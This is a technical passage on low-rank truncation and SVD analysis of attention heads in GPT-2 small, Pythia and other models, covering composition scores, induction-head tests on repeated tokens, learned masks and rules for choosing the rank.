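The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and A and B are the matrices that the signal passes through. An earlier head can feed a later head's queries, keys or values, and each case has its own product. For queries, it is the earlier head's W_OVᵀ times the later head's W_QK. For keys, it is the later head's W_QK times the earlier head's W_OV. For values, it is the later head's W_OV times the earlier head's W_OV.

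The formula also works for a single component. In the query case, putting σ u vᵀ in place of the earlier head's OV matrix gives

$$CS = \frac{\|\sigma\, v\, u^\top W_{QK}\|_F}{\sigma\,\|W_{QK}\|_F} = \frac{\|u^\top W_{QK}\|}{\|W_{QK}\|_F}$$

The singular value cancels, so the score depends only on whether the component writes in a direction that the later head reads. A component with a small singular value can therefore rank first. In GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen output direction would score about 1/√768, or 0.036.

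The same algebra explains why the score is so noisy for whole heads. The squared score of a whole OV matrix is the average of its components' squared scores, weighted by their squared singular values. Suppose a head has 64 equally strong components, one of which scores 0.3 while the others score 0.036. The whole head then scores only 0.052, even though one component scores about eight times as high as the others.

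### The name-selection experiment

Merullo and colleagues tested this ranking on the sentences about John and Mary. The task is called indirect object identification because the right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. The four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) signal which name to avoid. Mover head 9.9 reads their signal through its query and copies the name it attends to.

The inhibition score is the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". It ranges from 1, when all attention goes to "Mary", to −1, when all of it goes to the first "John".

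The component with the highest composition score with the mover head was the second-strongest in head 8.10, the third-strongest in 8.6 and the seventh-strongest in 7.9. Deleting one of these components at a time caused only the 7 to 14% drop reported in the first section, because the other inhibition heads still send the signal. A harsher edit reduced all four heads to a single component each. The average inhibition score was about 0.7 in the unedited model, about 0.3 when each head kept only the component with the highest composition score, and 0.04 when each head kept only its strongest component, which is truncation to k = 1.

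Both edits leave the heads with the same rank, but one preserves more than 40% of the effect and the other about 6%. This is the clearest evidence that singular values can be a poor guide to which components a behaviour depends on. Truncation might still work at a higher rank, since truncating heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 to rank seven would keep the best-matched component in all three, along with several others. One component per head isn't enough, because even the better edit reduced the score by more than half. The rest of the signal must pass through components with lower composition scores.

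Further experiments suggest that the chosen components carry the signal. The researchers replaced an inhibition head's output with a vector along its best-matched component and varied the vector's length, using 100 prompts in which the repeated name came first and 100 in which it came second. Moving the vector one way along the component made the mover head avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made the head avoid the second, whatever the names were. Other components and randomly chosen heads did not have this effect.

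The inhibition score only measures attention in one head, so they also swapped the signal between pairs of nearly identical prompts and checked how the answers changed. The swap removed 97.5% of the gap between the two names' logits and reversed the model's preference in 35% of cases. A single direction optimised for this purpose reached 111.5% and 45.1%. The comparison suggests that the direction found from the weights alone was almost as good as an optimised one, although such swaps can mislead by activating pathways the model doesn't normally use (the "subspace illusion").

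Merullo and colleagues found a similar channel in Pythia-160M, which has published checkpoints from throughout its training. One of the model's inhibition heads sends its signal mainly through its third-strongest component. Inhibition grew stronger when they added this component from the finished model to the same head in earlier checkpoints, and weaker when they subtracted it.

#### How the number depends on the task

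One direction can distinguish two names, but longer lists need more directions. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, repeated all but one of them in a different order, and had the model supply the missing one. With more than two objects, varying one component mostly moved the mover head's attention to the first or last object. Varying three components together, each from a different inhibition head, could direct attention to any object, though this pattern began to break down at around nine or ten objects. An editor who chose k using sentences with two names could therefore damage the model's handling of longer lists without noticing.

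#### Where the composition score misleads

A high composition score shows that a connection is possible, but not that the model uses it for the task. For example, the strongest component of head 8.3 has a high composition score with the mover head, but deleting it lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01. The researchers found signs that this component helps the mover head attend to words that could plausibly come next.

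The score also failed to single out any component in the link from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5, so the ranking doesn't help choose which directions to keep in the best-known circuit. The score covers only direct connections between heads, so it doesn't account for a feed-forward layer that transforms the signal on the way. Models with rotary embeddings also have no single QK matrix to put in the formula.

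### Do singular directions match what a head looks for?

All this assumes that singular directions are sensible units. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that represents some property of a token, such as being a name. If a head's features did not align with its singular directions, every component would mix several features, and no choice of components would separate them.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, argue that QK matrices tend to avoid this problem. They trained a toy model that stored 20 features in 10 dimensions. One head had to attend whenever feature x was present in the current token and feature y in an earlier one. The trained QK matrix had one large singular value, and the two singular directions for that value matched x and y.

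The reason is that the head has to give this pair a high score and every other pair a low one. The researchers proved that, in a simplified version of this setting, the best QK matrix has rank one:

$$W_{QK} \propto (\Sigma_X^{-1} x)(\Sigma_Y^{-1} y)^\top$$

Σ_X is the sum of the outer products of all the features that can appear in the current token, and Σ_Y is the same for the earlier token. If the features are spread evenly in every direction, both matrices are multiples of the identity and the singular directions are exactly x and y. Otherwise, the singular directions shift away from x and y to compensate for the uneven spread.

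In a larger toy model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to attend to 20 pairs of features, some more strongly than others. Each pair matched its own component, and the more important pairs had larger singular values. This is the ideal case for truncation, because keeping the top k components keeps the k most important pairs.

Real heads may not meet the conditions. The features have to add up linearly, the head has to respond to specific pairs of them, and there can't be more pairs than the head has dimensions. When there were too many pairs, the toy model put the least important ones together on the weakest component, where the head could no longer distinguish them.

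The proof of approximate alignment also requires the features to be spread fairly evenly, with a measure of unevenness below 0.5. But the researchers estimate that this measure ranges from 10 to 55 across the layers of GPT-2 small. When they tested the toy model at that level, the average cosine similarity between features and singular directions stayed above 0.75. They call this good alignment, but a singular direction with a cosine similarity of 0.75 to a feature captures only 56% of the feature's squared length.

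The researchers tested alignment in real models indirectly, because nobody has a definitive list of a real model's features. If components match features, only a few components should contribute to the score when a head attends to a position. Since softmax depends only on differences between scores, they took the score of the attended position minus the average score of the others and broke it down by component.

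In Pythia-160M, the heads involved in the task with the two names typically needed only one to four components to reach the full difference. The contributions became concentrated in these few components during training. Randomly rotating the singular directions while leaving the singular values unchanged removed this concentration. The concentration therefore depends on the directions themselves, even though nearly equal singular values make some directions unstable.

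But the largest contributions often came from components with some of the smallest singular values, because the inputs projected strongly onto them. So the singular directions can be the right units to keep or remove even where ranking them by singular value gives the wrong order.

#### How many components different heads use

*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* shows that the number of directions varies between heads. The study ran 256 name prompts through GPT-2 small and, whenever a head put more than half its attention on one token, split the attention score into its 64 contributions. It treated the largest group of contributions that summed to zero or less as noise and set it aside. Usually 20 or fewer contributions remained, and often only two or three.

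| Head in GPT-2 small | Role | QK components used when it attends |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Previous-token head | Mostly one |
| 8.6 | Inhibition head | About six |
| 9.9 | Mover head | A larger but consistent set |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token head | A broad set |

The pattern makes sense because a head that attends to the previous position may need to check only one feature, whereas a head that attends to identical tokens has to compare tokens along many dimensions.

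These counts are not safe values of k because they include only the components that raise the attended position's score, and the others may be lowering the scores of competing positions. The study also found that heads use a consistent set of components when they are not attending strongly to any token, and that this set is completely different from the one they use when they are. Keeping only the components that are active when a head attends could make it attend when it should not.

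### Ranking by output on real text

A weak OV component can dominate a head's output if the input projects strongly onto it, as the two-component example in the first section showed. The third ranking in the table above therefore orders components by their average contribution to the output energy over a sample of text.

The best edit of this kind need not keep whole components at all. Let M be the OV matrix and M′ a replacement of rank k. The aim is to minimise the average of

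$$\|(M - M')\,x\|^2$$

over the vectors x that the head actually reads. The solution is M′ = PM, where P projects onto the k strongest principal directions of the head's own outputs. In practice, an editor can run the model on sample text, record what the head writes at each position, and find the k directions that account for most of its squared length. Replacing W_O with P W_O then completes the edit. It is a projection on the writing side, and it works with rotary embeddings and shared values.

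Recording a head's outputs also lets the editor preserve their mean. If the head always writes roughly the same amount along a deleted direction, later layers may depend on that constant. The editor can subtract the mean before finding the principal directions, then add the deleted part of the mean to the layer's output bias.

The method finds the directions along which the head writes most, but later layers may respond more strongly to a direction along which the head writes little. An editor can allow for this by deleting each component in turn and measuring the change in the model's loss, which is the negative log-probability the model gives the correct next token. That takes 64 runs per head in GPT-2 small. Deleting one component at a time can still understate a component's importance if another component or head sends the same signal, as the inhibition heads do.

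#### Evidence from the unembedding

The best direct comparison of these rankings uses a different kind of matrix, the unembedding, which maps the model's final vector to logits. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, removed 5, 10 or 20% of the matrix's directions in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Xu replaced the removed part of the final vector with its average over sample text.

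Removing the directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss more than removing the same number of random directions. This happened in every model at every level of truncation, even though in nearly every case the logits changed less than they did with random removal.

The explanation lies in the softmax. After "She poured the milk into the", a model might find "cup" and "glass" almost equally likely. Moving both logits together has little effect on the choice between them, but a small change in their difference can reverse it. For small changes δℓ to the logits, the effect on the prediction is approximately

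$$F = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{t < t'} p_t\, p_{t'}\, (\delta\ell_t - \delta\ell_{t'})^2$$

where p_t is the probability of token t. Only pairs of likely tokens count for much. The singular value instead gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, and nearly all of them are implausible at any given moment. Xu found that the leading candidates differ unusually strongly along the smallest singular directions.

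Ranking the same singular directions by their average effect on F solved the problem. Removing the lowest-ranked 10 or 20% raised the loss less than random removal did in all ten models. Xu also tried a truncation adapted from the compression method SVD-LLM. It weights by real activations to choose the subspace that best preserves the logits on sample text, and it did better still in most models. Weighting by real activations was therefore enough to avoid most of the damage without measuring the loss.

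Xu's result concerns the unembedding, and Xu leaves open whether it holds earlier in a model. Later layers may compensate for an error in a head's output, but no layers follow the unembedding. QK matrices may have a similar problem, because attention also uses a softmax and often depends on a small difference between two leading positions, though the size of the effect may differ.

### Learning a mask for one task

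The fourth approach lets training choose the components. *Beyond Components* attaches a number m between 0 and 1 to every component of every head and feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only these masks to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_m) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions p_m are from the original predictions p. The second penalises every component that stays switched on, and λ sets the balance between the two.

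The study trained separate masks for three tasks. The first was the task with the two names. In the second, the model completed text such as "from the year 1314 to the year 13" so that the second year was later than the first. In the third, it chose between "he" and "she" to match a name.

| Task | Components masked out | KL divergence | Exact match | Accuracy, masked and full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
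| Two names | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.70 and 0.79 |
| Later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | 0.33 | Not applicable |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.75 and 0.77 |

In the study, the masks kept the model's predictions much closer to the original than selecting components by singular value or at random did. Keeping a few per cent of the components preserved much of the model's behaviour on the pronoun task, but the exact-match rate for years was poor. The study masked the whole model at once, so its results don't give a rank for any single head.

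A component's mask value often did not match the size of its singular value. In head 11.7, the strongest OV component has a singular value of 22.07 and promotes "her" and "herself", but its mask was almost zero. Its activity was nearly the same in prompts about men (0.755) and women (0.774), and multiplying that difference by the singular value gives a change of only 0.4 in the head's output. The strongest component of head 10.9 has a singular value of just 9.15, but its mask was 1. Its activity went from −0.273 for men to 0.652 for women, which changes the output by 8.5. The masks also kept the 31st-strongest component of head 6.3, which truncating to rank 30 would delete.

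To test whether the pronoun components cause the model's choice between "he" and "she", the researchers replaced the components' activity in prompts about men with its average in prompts about women, and the reverse. The first swap turned 83.5% of "he" predictions into "she". The reverse swap turned only 4.7% of "she" predictions into "he", or 67% when the researchers also doubled the components' singular values. The components influence the pronoun, but other parts of the model must help to produce "she".

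An editor can't simply delete every OV component with a mask of zero. During training, a masked OV component still produced an output, but took its input from a contrasting prompt, such as one with a name of the other gender. The component in head 11.7 writes about 17 units along its output direction with either prompt, so swapping the input changed almost nothing, while deleting the component would remove all 17 units. The editor should therefore remove each masked component from the weights and add its average output to the bias. QK masks don't have this problem because training did switch those components off.

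A mask also depends on the prompts used to produce it. A head can have several functions, so a component that doesn't affect the choice of pronoun may be essential on other prompts.

### A rule for choosing

The choice depends mainly on what the edit is for:

1. Fix the behaviour, the measurement and the acceptable loss of performance before looking at any ranking. Set some prompts aside for the final test.
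2. If the aim is a simpler head that behaves much as before on ordinary text, rank directions by the head's output on real text. If the aim is to isolate a signal to a known later head, use the composition score to propose components, then delete them to check that they matter. If the aim is to preserve one task and contrasting prompts are available, learn a mask.
3. Run plain truncation by singular value as a baseline, and also keep the same number of randomly chosen components. A more elaborate ranking is worth using only if it beats both.
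4. Lower k from h in steps and measure the behaviour at each one. Take the smallest k that stays within the limit. If the ranking is by singular value and the cut falls between near-equal values, raise k to the next gap.
5. For an OV edit, repeat the test with the average of the deleted output added to the bias. If performance recovers, the behaviour needed a constant and not the information in the deleted directions.

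For a QK edit, the sample text in step 4 should include passages where the head is normally inactive, because the components that keep it inactive may differ from those that matter when it is active.

The resulting k applies only to the behaviour and prompts it was tested on. Most of the evidence behind the rule comes from GPT-2 small and sentences with two names, where the signal runs through a few narrow channels. Repeated-token prediction is harder because an induction head needs more than one QK component, and the composition score doesn't identify which others to keep. There is no good way yet to predict k for these heads from their weights, so the editor has to find it by testing.

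## Testing the edit on repeated tokens

Repeated random tokens are the standard test for an induction head, because a model can predict the repeats only by copying from earlier in the sequence. This makes them a natural way to test how far such a head can be truncated, but small choices in building the test can change the result considerably.

### Building the sequences

The test input is two or three consecutive copies of a block of L tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The model runs once on the whole sequence. The logits at each position predict the next token, so the prediction for position t comes from position t − 1. Getting this index wrong reduces a near-perfect score to almost zero.

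Every sequence needs fresh random tokens so that the model can't predict the repeat from memorised text. Song and colleagues trained toy models on repeated segments drawn from a fixed pool. With fewer than about 740 segments in the pool, the models failed to learn copying within 20,000 training steps, though they could still memorise small pools. A large pretrained model has memorised many real phrases, but it won't have memorised a random string of 25 tokens.

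Tokens should also be distinct within a block. If a token occurs twice, it has two successors, and matching that token alone doesn't determine which one to copy. If tokens are drawn independently from GPT-2's 50,257, about 0.6% of 25-token blocks contain a duplicate, but about a third of 200-token blocks do. Sampling without replacement prevents duplicates.

To find a model's induction heads and previous-token heads, Song and colleagues ran it on 100 sequences in which a 25-token block appeared twice. To measure the effect of an edit, they used 50 sequences in which a block appeared three times, and scored only the third copy, starting from its sixth token. They don't give the block length for this second set. If it was also 25 tokens, they scored 20 tokens per sequence, or 1,000 in all.

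A third copy makes the task easier because each token has two earlier occurrences with the same successor. This makes the unedited model's score steadier, but some damage can go unnoticed because a head that misses one match can still copy the right token from the other. Scoring the second copy is a stricter test, though its first token has to be left out because nothing before it indicates that a repeat has begun. It is best to report scores for the second and third copies separately.

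### What to measure

Accuracy is the share of scored positions at which the right token has the highest logit. Picking at random from the whole vocabulary would be right once in 50,257 tries. A more useful baseline is 4%, the accuracy of picking at random from the tokens in a 25-token block, without regard to their order. An edited model that scores 4% may therefore still be copying from the block, but from the wrong positions.

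The probability of the right token is a more sensitive measure than accuracy. If an edit lowers it from 0.95 to 0.55 at every position, accuracy stays at 100%, because no other token can have a probability above 0.45. Song and colleagues used accuracy in one experiment and probability in the other, so the sizes of the two effects can't be compared directly.

Neither number separates the edited head from the rest of the model. For a QK edit, the most direct measure is the attention-based induction score:

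$$\text{induction score} = \text{average over } t \text{ of } A_{t,\;t-L+1}$$

Here t ranges over the positions in the second copy of the block, and t − L + 1 is the position just after the current token's earlier occurrence. In a third copy, attention to t − 2L + 1 should also count, because that position holds the same token as t − L + 1.

This score is useless for an OV edit, because it would stay perfect even if the head no longer copied anything. The copying test that Wang and colleagues devised for heads in GPT-2 small is a better measure. It converts a head's output directly into vocabulary scores and checks whether the token the head attended to ranks at the top. When Merullo and colleagues applied it, mover head 9.9 passed 100% of the time and head 8.3 never did. Repeating the test at each k would show the k at which an induction head stops copying, regardless of what the other heads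 do.

Song and colleagues also checked the match between two heads from the weights alone. For each token A, they computed

$$e_A^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_C$$

for every token C in the vocabulary, and counted how often the highest value fell on C = A. An editor can truncate either matrix and recompute this token-matching ratio without running the model. Song and colleagues used it on a toy model without feed-forward layers. In GPT-2, feed-forward layers change the token vectors before the heads read them, so the ratio is only a rough screen there.

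All these head-level measures are needed because models have many induction heads. Song and colleagues list ten in GPT-2 small: 5.0, 5.1, 5.5, 5.8, 6.9, 7.2, 7.10, 7.11, 8.1 and 9.6. Truncating one of them may barely affect the model's accuracy, even if the edit ruins that head completely. One safeguard is to compare truncation with full ablation of the same head:

$$\text{share preserved} = \frac{P_k - P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{full}} - P_{\text{ablated}}}$$

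where P is the average probability of the right token. A value near 1 is good news only if the denominator is clearly larger than its sampling error. If ablating the head makes no difference, the editor can ablate the other induction heads first, so that the model depends on the one under test. The share can also be negative after a QK edit, because a head that attends to the wrong positions may do more harm than a missing one.

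### One repeated token, and loops in ordinary text

A sequence in which one token appears hundreds of times does not test matching, because every earlier position holds the same token and a head copies the right answer wherever it attends. A head would pass even with its QK matrix truncated to rank zero. If a model fails on such a sequence, a failed match can't be the cause.

When a model gets stuck in a loop in ordinary text, writing the same sentence over and over, its output becomes part of its input, so an edit that changes one word can change everything after it. In the repeated-token test, the researcher supplies the entire sequence, so a wrong prediction doesn't change the input at the next position.

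The words in a loop are also predictable for reasons unrelated to copying. Song and colleagues removed the 50 heads with the highest induction scores from several models, then tested the models on the task with the two names. Accuracy hardly changed with ordinary names but dropped significantly when arbitrary symbols such as "&^" replaced them. Their explanation is that models can rely on memorised facts for ordinary prompts. If so, a model may continue a loop of familiar phrases even after an edit has destroyed its induction heads.

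### Keeping or removing a shared subspace

Song and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, February 2025) came closest to testing truncation on repeated tokens. They edited many heads at once, using a subspace the heads share rather than each head's own SVD.

The experiment tests what they call the common bridge representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the previous-token heads in a model all write into one small subspace of the residual stream, and the induction heads all read their keys from it. In the ideal case,

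$$W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} = V U^\top, \qquad W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} = U V^\top$$

The columns of V are an orthonormal basis for the shared subspace, and the columns of U are an orthonormal basis for the part of a token's vector that identifies it. Multiplying the two matrices gives UUᵀ. If the current token is A and some earlier position follows token C, that position gets the score

$$e_A^\top\, U U^\top e_C$$

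which measures how similar A and C look through U. The score tends to be highest when C is A, and that is the match an induction head needs. Real weights add noise to both matrices, so Song and colleagues had to estimate V:

1. They scored every head on the two-block sequences and took the heads with the highest previous-token and induction scores.
2. They paired each induction head with each previous-token head and multiplied the QK matrix of one by the OV matrix of the other. If the hypothesis holds, the product should have unusually large diagonal entries. They kept the heads from pairs whose average diagonal entry exceeded the overall average by at least 2.3 standard deviations, up to ten heads of each kind. On average, nine previous-token heads and seven induction heads per model survived.
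3. They computed V, with r dimensions, from the surviving induction heads by the stacking method described under projection edits. In a May 2025 talk, Zhong (2025), in *Can LLMs solve compositional tasks?*, calls this step a pooled SVD.
4. They made two versions of the model, one that keeps only the shared subspace and one that removes it. Both edits applied to the 25% of heads with the highest induction scores, which is 36 heads in GPT-2 small and 256 in Llama 2 7B.
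5. They measured accuracy on the third block of the 50 sequences.

Song and colleagues report the results in charts and give no accuracies in the text. They describe the loss as mild when only the subspace is kept and heavy when it is removed. They tried a range of ranks in GPT-2 and one fixed rank, about 5% of d, in each of nine larger models. Zhong (2025) wrote in a blog post that the hypothesis "appears to hold broadly" across the models tested.

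The comparison between the two edits is persuasive, at least in GPT-2. Keeping only the 50-dimensional subspace deletes the other 718 dimensions from the keys of 36 heads, while removing the subspace deletes only 50. The smaller deletion does far more damage, so the amount deleted can't explain the result. The unedited heads can't explain it either, since they are the same in both versions of the model and did not prevent the damage when the subspace was removed. Also testing a version with 50 random dimensions removed would strengthen the case.

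#### How tight the restriction was

The evidence varies much more across the ten models than a rule of "5% of d" suggests. The table compares the rank r with the head dimension and with the largest number of dimensions from which the listed induction heads could together read keys. The last column counts shared key weights only once.

| Model | Rank r of the subspace | Head dimension | Key dimensions the listed induction heads can read, at most |
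|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 50 | 64 | 640 |
| GPT-2 XL | 80 | 64 | 640 |
| Gemma 7B | 150 | 256 | 1,792 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 170 | 256 | 2,304 |
| Llama 2 7B | 200 | 128 | 1,280 |
| Llama 3 8B | 200 | 128 | 640 |
| Mistral 7B | 200 | 128 | 256 |
| OLMo 7B | 200 | 128 | 768 |
| Pythia 7B | 200 | 128 | 1,280 |
| Falcon 7B | 220 | 64 | 64 |

Only GPT-2 small and the two Gemma models have an r smaller than the head dimension, so the projection necessarily lowers a head's rank only in those models. The mild loss of accuracy in Llama 2 7B shows that the induction heads can share a subspace, but not that any of them would work at a lower rank.

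Falcon 7B provides almost no evidence for or against the hypothesis. All ten of its listed induction heads are in layer 5, where every head uses the same key weights, so the stacked QK matrices read keys from only 64 dimensions. A 220-dimensional subspace computed from these matrices contains all 64, plus 156 arbitrary directions from the SVD software. Keeping the subspace leaves the ten heads unchanged, and removing it sets all their attention scores to zero. Both effects would occur even if the hypothesis were false. Mistral 7B has a milder version of the same problem, because its subspace can cover 200 of at most 256 dimensions.

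The strictest test, on GPT-2 small, projects 36 heads onto the same 50 dimensions. This changes the weights at least as much as truncating each head to its own best rank-50 QK matrix. If the model still works after the projection, it would probably still work after the truncation. But going from rank 64 to 50 is a small reduction, and most people who truncate a head want a much lower rank.

The projection also acts only on keys and leaves the OV matrices unchanged, so it doesn't show how many components an induction head needs to copy a token after finding it.

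### Swapping matrices between heads

If induction heads all read the same subspace, their QK matrices should be interchangeable. Song and colleagues tested this by shuffling the QK matrices among the selected induction heads, so that each head used another's QK matrix but kept its own OV matrix. For comparison, they replaced the same QK matrices with ones from randomly chosen heads outside the group. They also made the corresponding two edits to the OV matrices of the previous-token heads.

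They measured the average probability of the correct token in the third block, again from the sixth token onwards. Shuffling matrices within a group changed this probability only slightly, while bringing in matrices from outside the group reduced it significantly. The results were similar for the two-name and word-classification tasks, and for a fuzzy version of copying in which the model is given a list of lower-case words and has to continue it in capitals.

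Many of these swaps moved a matrix between layers. In GPT-2 small, the induction heads on the list range from layer 5 to layer 9. A QK matrix trained in layer 5 can work in layer 9 only if the information that "A came before" is still in roughly the same directions of the residual stream four layers later. A successful swap between layers is therefore stronger evidence for a shared subspace than the alignment of any single pair of heads.

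For an editor, interchangeable heads are a mixed blessing. They explain why truncating one head may have no visible effect on the model, since its neighbours look for the same signal. They also suggest a way to choose components for an induction head, which the composition score failed to provide. The editor could compute V from the other induction heads in the model and rank the head's own QK components by

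$$\sigma_i^2\, \|V^\top v_i\|^2$$

which is large if a component is strong and reads its keys from the shared subspace. Song and colleagues did not try this ranking, so it would need to beat plain truncation and a random choice before anyone relied on it.

### Why no single component stands out

Merullo and colleagues found no component that stood out in the composition score between heads 4.11 and 5.5. Both heads are on Song and colleagues' lists, with 4.11 at the top of the previous-token heads, and Song and colleagues found a clear shared subspace for a group that includes both.

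The two results are compatible because they concern different widths. A component stands out only if it matches the later head much better than its neighbours. Suppose the QK matrix of head 5.5 reads 64 key directions with equal strength. A component of head 4.11 that writes entirely within those directions gets a composition score of 1/√64, or 0.125, while a random direction gets about 0.036. If 50 components write within them, all 50 score 0.125, well above chance, but a plot of the scores shows a plateau and no spike.

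So a flat plot could mean that the two heads don't communicate or that they communicate over many components at once. Comparing the average score with that of random pairs of heads would help distinguish these cases. Using their own alignment measures, Song and colleagues found that the top ten previous-token and induction heads were strongly aligned compared with random pairs.

The task also requires a wide channel, because head 4.11 has to pass on which of 50,257 tokens came before. The inhibition heads only have to indicate which of two names to avoid, so a single number is enough.

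Duplicate-token heads fit the same pattern. Merullo and colleagues found that head 3.0 sends its signal to the inhibition heads mainly through its second- and third-strongest OV components. On long sequences of random tokens with some duplicates inserted, the output directions of these two components separated the duplicates from the other tokens quite well. Adding or subtracting a vector along these directions in the residual stream at one of the names changed which name the mover head avoided. Two dimensions seem to be enough to encode the simple fact that a token has occurred before. Truncating head 3.0's OV matrix to rank three would keep both components, while rank one would delete them.

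As described in the first section, Wang found that deleting just two dimensions of the stream removes most of a model's induction ability. That result is harder to reconcile with a wide channel. Two dimensions are far too few to identify the previous token among thousands. They may carry something else that every match depends on, so deleting them would break induction even though the tokens' identities remain in the stream.

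### How many dimensions copying needs

An OV matrix of rank 64 can copy a token even though it can't preserve every 768-dimensional token vector in full. The output only needs to identify the next token, and a short code is enough for that. Sixteen coordinates that are each +1 or −1 give 65,536 different codes, which is more than the number of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

A heuristic estimate shows how the difficulty grows as k shrinks. Suppose the truncated head turns each token into a random direction in k dimensions, and each token's logit is proportional to the overlap (the cosine similarity) between its own direction and the one the head writes. The right token has an overlap of 1. For a wrong token the overlap varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√k. Among n tokens, the largest overlap that arises by chance is roughly

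$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{k}}$$

With n = 50,257, the numerator is 21.65. The closest wrong token has an overlap of about 0.58 at k = 64 and 0.82 at k = 32. The formula reaches 1 near k = 22, which is impossible for two different directions, so it overstates the problem at low ranks. A better approximation for small k is

$$\sqrt{1 - n^{-2/(k-1)}}$$

| k | Closest wrong token out of 50,257 | Closest wrong token out of 24 |
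|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

In this idealised model the correct token always scores highest, even at k = 8, but its margin shrinks from 0.46 at k = 64 to 0.02 at k = 8. At low ranks, a little noise from elsewhere in the transformer could therefore reverse the result. The correct token's probability will fall before accuracy does, which is another reason to record both.

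The last column of the table is about the QK matrix. To find the right position, an induction head only has to distinguish the current token from the others in the text so far, and a 25-token block contains 24 others. To copy a token, the head has to give it a higher logit than every other token in the vocabulary. On short blocks, matching should therefore work at a lower rank than copying, but this advantage should shrink as the blocks get longer. A rank that seems high enough for 25 different tokens may be too low for a text with several hundred.

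#### A weak signal or a confused one

The same model gives the strength of signal the head needs. Let s be the logit that the head gives the right token. For the right token to be as likely as all the others combined, s has to satisfy approximately

$$s - \frac{s^2}{2k} = \ln n$$

The second term on the left comes from the wrong tokens that happen to overlap with the right one. The required logit is about 11.9 at k = 64 and 13.8 at k = 32, so halving the rank raises it by only 16%.

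Truncation also lowers the logit. If all 64 components contribute equally, deleting half of them cuts a logit of 11.9 to about 6. The head then fails mainly because its output is too weak, even though the remaining components still identify the token. An editor can check for this by multiplying the kept singular values by a constant, in this case 2, and running the test again. If accuracy recovers, the kept components contained enough information and the output was just too weak. If it doesn't, the deleted components carried information that the others could not replace. Rescaling is a second edit, so the results should list it separately from plain truncation.

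The model above is best used to decide which ranks and block lengths to try. Its numbers are not predictions for a real head, since real token vectors are not random. For example, "cup" with and without a leading space have similar vectors, so some wrong tokens lie much closer than they would by chance. However, training may spread the codes out better than chance does, and several induction heads usually add their outputs, which averages out some of their errors. The model also ignores that induction heads sometimes copy a related token instead of the identical one.

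### Truncating a single head

Neither Song and colleagues nor Merullo and colleagues truncated one induction, previous-token or duplicate-token head by its own SVD and measured the effect on repeated tokens. Their results do suggest what to expect from three heads in GPT-2 small:

| Head | QK matrix | OV matrix | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.11, previous-token | Few components should do | Many needed, to pass on which token came before | Induction scores of later heads |
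| 5.5, induction | More than one needed, rising with block length | Many needed, to single out one token in the vocabulary | Its own induction score for QK, the copying test for OV |
| 3.0, duplicate-token | Many needed, to compare tokens | The three strongest may do | Whether its output separates repeated tokens from new ones |

The entries for the QK matrices in heads 4.11 and 3.0 are based on the counts of active components in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. These counts are only a rough guide to k.

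The two kinds of edit to head 4.11 should also fail in different ways. Too much QK truncation stops the head from attending to the previous position, which is visible in its own attention pattern. An excessive OV truncation leaves that pattern unchanged, and the damage appears only in later layers, where the induction heads can no longer match the current token to its earlier occurrence, so a check of the edited head's attention alone would miss it.

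A reasonable first experiment would truncate head 5.5's QK matrix to ranks 50, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 1, and test each rank on repeated blocks of 25, 100 and 300 tokens. Three copies of a 300-token block fit within GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens. If the capacity estimate is roughly right, the head should fail on longer blocks at higher ranks than on shorter ones. If it fails on all three lengths at the same rank, it is probably losing something other than its ability to tell tokens apart.

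## Results on multiple choice, reasoning and image tasks

Researchers have tested rank reduction on tasks other than copying, applying it to selected heads, to all the attention weights of a layer, and to the feed-forward layers. In one large language model, severely reducing the rank of selected heads left performance about the same. Reducing the rank of whole matrices has sometimes raised accuracy by more than ten points. The usual explanation, that the deleted components were noise, fits only some of the results.

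### Heads that pick the answer letter

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model from 2022, answers multiple-choice questions. They used six topics from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark where the model must reply A, B, C or D. Few models could do this at the time. With five worked examples in the prompt, Chinchilla 70B chose the right letter 68% of the time, while the 7B version scored 26%, about the same as guessing.

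The researchers measured how much each head and feed-forward layer directly raised the logit of the right letter relative to the average of the four letters' logits. 32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Among them were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the label of the right answer and copy that letter. Earlier heads attend to the text of the right answer and pass the result into the queries of the "correct letter" heads, which don't appear to work out the answer themselves.

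To build low-rank versions of the correct letter heads, Lieberum and colleagues used activations, not weights:

1. They ran 1,024 prompts and recorded each head's query at the last token and its keys and values at the four labels.
2. They subtracted the average query from the queries and the average key from the keys. Only the dot product of the two remainders distinguished the right label from the others.
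3. They ran an SVD on the centred queries and keys together and kept the three strongest directions out of 128. These held roughly 65 to 80% of the variance. For the values, which they did not centre, three directions held 80 to 90%.

Four answer options would produce three directions in almost any head that does this job. If each label has its own typical key, subtracting the average makes the four keys sum to zero, so they span at most three dimensions. The measured keys did form four clusters arranged as a tetrahedron. A test with ten options might well need nine directions, so the number of directions depends at least as much on the number of options as on the head.

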